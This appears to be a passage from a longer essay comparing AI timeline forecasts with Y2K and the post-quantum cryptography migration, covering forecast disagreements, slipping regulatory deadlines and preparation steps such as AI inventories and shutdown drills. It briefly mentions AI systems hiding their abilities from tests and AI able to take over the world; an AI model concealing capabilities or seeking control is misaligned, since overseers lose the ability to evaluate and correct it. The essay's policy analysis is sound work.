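AI forecasts published in 2026 differ by decades. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead belong to the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI.

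In June the Forecasting Research Institute published its expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which was 2050. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether such forecasts can be graded, the panel defined AGI as outperforming the top tenth of experts in 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In October the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted that AGI would come in 2027, but Lee points out that the report doesn't define it.

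Forecasts of transformative AI differ partly because they define it differently, since AI could replace programmers well before it matched experts at most other work. The wording of a question can matter even more. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2098.

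Forecasts also change quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its forecast dates had hardly moved. Then METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was doing some of the research. The August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November, even on its most aggressive settings. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts an automated researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

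The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Naam is much more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that forecasters rely on benchmarks made up of tidy tasks with clear answers, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks in everyday research. Naam had little data on Anthropic, the company METR studied, so his findings and METR's could both be right.

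Inc. Russia reported in late November that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that when informed people disagree this much about when AGI will arrive, everyone should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Expected |
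|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, reported by Lee | June 2026 | AGI as the institute defines it | Median 2050 |
| AI researchers, reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Even chance by 2042 |
| The same researchers | December 2024 | Automation of every occupation | Even chance by 2098 |
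| Ord, for Forethought | 2026 | AI able to take over the world, and doubling the pace of science | Median 2038, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Automated researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Automated researcher | Somewhat under 50 percent in 2027 |
| Legg, reported by Inc. Russia | November 2026 | AGI | 65 percent by 2028 |

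Companies fixing the Y2K bug could count back from 2000, but a government that needs three years to train AI inspectors is already late if some of these forecasts are right and has two decades to spare if others are. Ord expects many ministers to pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Managers can likewise pick the quantum forecast that suits them.

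### Earlier comparisons

Several writers have compared AI with Y2K and drawn different lessons. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a forum post, presents the Y2K repairs as an example of worldwide cooperation that people worried about AI should want to repeat. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) LeadDev, a site for software managers, lists AI safety among the problems that early, coordinated engineering could solve.

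According to the forum post, Y2K was easier because it had an end date, no opponent could undo a repair, and anyone could test a system by moving its clock. *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* (Bryan, 2026), a personal blog post, adds that nobody wanted the date fault, whereas millions of people are trying to make AI more powerful.

*New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) focuses more on the origins of the Y2K problem than on its deadline. US standards of 1968 and 1971 allowed two-digit years. Robert Bemer published a warning about them in 1971, long before most managers took notice. The shortcut became dangerous because power companies, banks and telephone networks came to run on computers, so even people who never used a computer depended on them. Loeb would like people to worry less about doomsday and more about where organizations are now building AI into the same systems to save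 money.

In *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares quantum computing companies with AI companies. He writes that the companies racing to build quantum computers have no plans to slow down so that security staff can catch up. They reason that it is better for an American company working in the open to have one first than a foreign intelligence service, and that organizations that ignored years of warnings will act only after a shock. Aaronson notes that this reasoning closely resembles the arguments AI companies give for racing, and that it is convenient for the people who make it.

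In a comment on the post, Gidney noted that new products kept adopting breakable encryption for three decades after Shor published his algorithm, including Bitcoin in 2009 and Ethereum in 2015. He finds the individual decisions understandable but calls the combined result a "massive societal blunder". Loeb made a similar point about two-digit years.

None of these writers treats the slow migration to post-quantum cryptography as evidence of how organizations will prepare for AI. Any such lesson is an untested inference from one field to another.

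### What probably carries over

The surveys showed that believing the quantum threat was near did not get companies to start migrating. In the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Yet organizations that use AI are unready for much smaller problems. In ISACA's 2026 AI survey of more than 3,400 auditors, security staff and other specialists, 56 percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and another 7 percent thought it would take more than an hour. The survey covered systems already in use, but an organization that cannot stop one of those is unlikely to manage better with a more capable one. Persuading a company that AI will transform its business in 2028 rather than 2035 may therefore change little.

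PQC also shows that research which ends in a standard does not end in use, because about half of the surveyed companies had still not begun two years after NIST finished. People who are building AI safety as a research field should expect a gap of some years between a paper showing that a method works and a laboratory, regulator or hospital that uses it. Mosca's inequality adapts easily:

research time + uptake time < time until transformative AI.

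Suppose a team starts in January 2027 and needs four years to develop a reliable test of whether an AI system is hiding its abilities. Kokotajlo, in odds that Ord reproduces, gives a 28 percent chance that AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all mental work will arrive in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next and 13 percent in the one after. If laboratories take two years to adopt the test, they will have it by January 2033, when the next term ends, and the chance that this is before such AI arrives is 37 percent. If they take six years, the chance falls to 24 percent. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, so both chances would now be lower. On Ord's own median of 2038, even six-year adoption is slightly more likely than not to be in time. If adoption took ten years, the fast end of NIST's estimate for past changes of cryptographic algorithm, the test would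 probably be too late on either forecast.

A safety team can do little about when transformative AI arrives, but it can often shorten the time adoption takes, as Cloudflare did by turning on post-quantum encryption before the standard was final. The team could get a similar head start by developing its test with the people who will run it before each release.

Adoption also depends on trained people, and 18 of the 24 US agencies lacked them. Ord recalls not knowing what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they first met ten years ago. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want to hire them. Ord thinks people working on AI risk undervalue projects that take five years or more. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year project keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have.

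Government deadlines might speed up adoption, but those for AI have already slipped. Under the European Union's AI Act, the first duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. In late July the EU moved them to December 2027, and others to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. This gave companies that had not prepared for the first set another sixteen months. The US deadlines for PQC, by contrast, have so far moved earlier.

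Companies can change their own commitments even more easily. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said that it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The pledge had depended on what the AI could do rather than on a date. Whether AI rules should use dates or capability triggers is an open question, but a trigger is no firmer than a date if the company that chose it can rewrite it.

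Somebody also has to decide when AI has reached a trigger. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's current policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration." Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that the public version of METR's report leaves out some of the findings that most shaped its conclusions about risk. Outsiders therefore cannot check her reading.

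### Where AI differs

A bank that fears quantum computers can install ML-KEM today, but nobody has a finished method for making a very capable AI system reliably do what its developers intend. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align the automated researcher they expect in 2027. A law requiring every laboratory to align its systems by 2030 would work no better than a PQC deadline set in 2010, when there was no standard to install. Regulators could still set deadlines for things that laboratories know how to do, such as protecting their models from theft or letting outsiders test them. They could also forbid laboratories from training a more capable system until somebody has a method to control it.

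AI developers can also influence when the threat arrives. A bank cannot slow down the companies that build quantum computers, but the few leading AI laboratories could slow themselves down, or governments could make them. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause would delay the threat and so increase the right-hand side of the inequality.

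Because few companies are involved, safety measures for AI could in principle spread the way post-quantum encryption spread through browsers. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts the common view that coordination to limit AI risk is infeasible, and notes that four people in the race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. The vote on shorter certificate lifetimes partly supports her, since the issuers changed their position once the four main browser makers agreed.

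But browser makers gave up almost nothing, whereas a laboratory that pauses alone may lose its customers to one that carries on. Anthropic's new policy makes an exception for that situation. Browser makers could also refuse an issuer's certificates, and no laboratory has similar power over its rivals. Grace's example can also support the opposite conclusion, because those four people believe in the danger and have kept going.

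Whatever AI labs do, hospitals, banks and power companies will each have to decide how much to rely on AI and how they would manage without it. These decisions are more like the ones companies face about their internal machines, where post-quantum cryptography has hardly spread.

AI gives more warning than quantum computing probably will, if Babbush and colleagues are right that the last steps in quantum computing could be quick and partly secret. Anyone can try each new public AI model, and forecasters can revise their predicted dates within three months, as Lifland's group did.

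These signs have not produced agreement, however, as the dispute between Naam and the forecasters shows, and some of them are not public. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress has not sped up, and the acceleration becomes clear only when the companies' unreleased models are included. A plan to wait for an obvious signal would therefore depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

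### The case against naming a year

People who want faster preparation for AI could try to copy Y2K by naming a year, but Ord advises against this because the public may write off everyone who mentioned the year if it passes quietly. His example is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. While interviewing Kokotajlo, Rodriguez said that about a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Kokotajlo had once thought 2027 the most likely midpoint, but by the time the group was writing, he regarded it as an illustrative early case. Many news outlets still reported it as a precise prediction.

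*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026), the group's February assessment of its own scenario, found that progress on what it could measure had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Company revenue was slightly ahead, and scores on a standard coding test were well behind. At that pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, new data had raised the figure to about 75 percent, and in November the group concluded that the automated researcher was likely to arrive in 2027 after all. A reader who had dismissed the scenario in February would have had to reconsider by November, and may have to do so again if Naam turns out to be right.

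The record of other forecasts is mixed. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions, and four were wrong, including the claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Both results can be true because the ledger collects the most prominent claims, which tend to be the boldest. Someone who plans around the typical forecast may therefore be unprepared, though naming an early year carries a real risk of being wrong.

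When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the people who warned of it can lose credibility even if the warning was sound. After January 2000, some people began to wonder whether experts had misled them about Y2K. *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, in The Conversation, argues that this is exactly the wrong lesson, while Quiggin would reply that much of the money was wasted. The argument has lasted more than 25 years, even though Y2K had a fixed date and a fault that anyone could demonstrate. AI has neither, so if 2027 passed without a disaster, it would be even harder to tell whether the warnings had been sound.

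The best reply to Ord is that officials can set a deadline without predicting when the threat will arrive. The White House's December 2030 date for federal encryption is when the work should be finished, and it won't have been wrong if no quantum computer can break RSA in 2031. Gidney likewise supports NIST's schedule without expecting a large enough quantum computer by 2030. Officials could also set a date for AI inspections because inspections take time to organize and a mistake would be harmful, without claiming to know when AGI will come.

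This separation is hard to maintain in public. If someone asks why the date is 2029 and an official answers that AGI will arrive in 2030, the official has tied the deadline to the forecast again. Ord thinks forecasters should say plainly that AGI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now. That is accurate, but it gives nobody a reason to start this month, so a deadline for a particular piece of work would still be useful.

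### Steps that pay whatever the date

Mowshowitz rejects any plan that depends on transformative AI arriving after 2027 or that fails if nothing decisive happens in 2027. People disagree about whether to prepare more for an early or a late arrival. One Effective Altruism Forum commenter on Ord's essay expects work aimed at an early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at a late arrival would be if AI comes early. Someone replying on LessWrong, another forum, is sceptical because AI companies use the possibility of an early arrival to justify racing. The other cases suggest several steps worth taking under any of the forecasts.

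Organizations can list where they use AI, what depends on each system and who is in charge of it. A fifth of respondents to ISACA's survey did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. The US agencies' encryption inventories show that agencies file a list when one is due every year, and that someone outside the agency has to check it. An AI list is easier to make now than it will be once AI is in as many products as cryptography is.

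They can also practise switching AI off. According to the forum post on Y2K, Chrysler shut an assembly plant in mid-1997, set its clocks to 31 December 1999, and found that the security system would not let anyone in or out. A hospital can't run such a test on AI systems that don't exist yet, but it can turn off its current AI tools for a day to find out which appointments, prescriptions or alarms stop working. The exercise would be worth doing just to prepare for ordinary breakdowns and hacking attacks, even if the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right about 2050.

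Companies that depend on one supplier's AI can prepare to replace it, as cryptographic agility allows them to replace an algorithm. A widely used AI model could turn out to have a serious flaw, as the encryption candidate SIKE did. Companies could practice switching regularly, as they do with frequent certificate renewals, by moving a test system to a different AI model every few months. This would expose hidden dependencies while they are still easy to fix.

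Governments can train inspectors and arrange their access to AI laboratories. In both the Y2K repairs and the encryption inventories, outside reviewers found gaps that agencies' own reports had missed. METR's study of Anthropic is an early example of outside review in AI, although its redactions show that inspectors also need the right to publish. Recruiting and training enough inspectors takes time, as the long queue to validate cryptographic products shows.

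Officials can draft AI rules before there is enough support to pass them. Chatham House, a British policy institute, considers binding international governance of AI stalled, but thinks a major crisis could quickly change what is politically possible. That change will only help if the text is ready. Officials had apparently not published the proposed PQC contract rule five months after Trump ordered it, even though they had finished standards to refer to. Officials writing an AI rule from scratch would have to agree on definitions first, so a government that begins after the crisis could easily still be drafting when attention fades.
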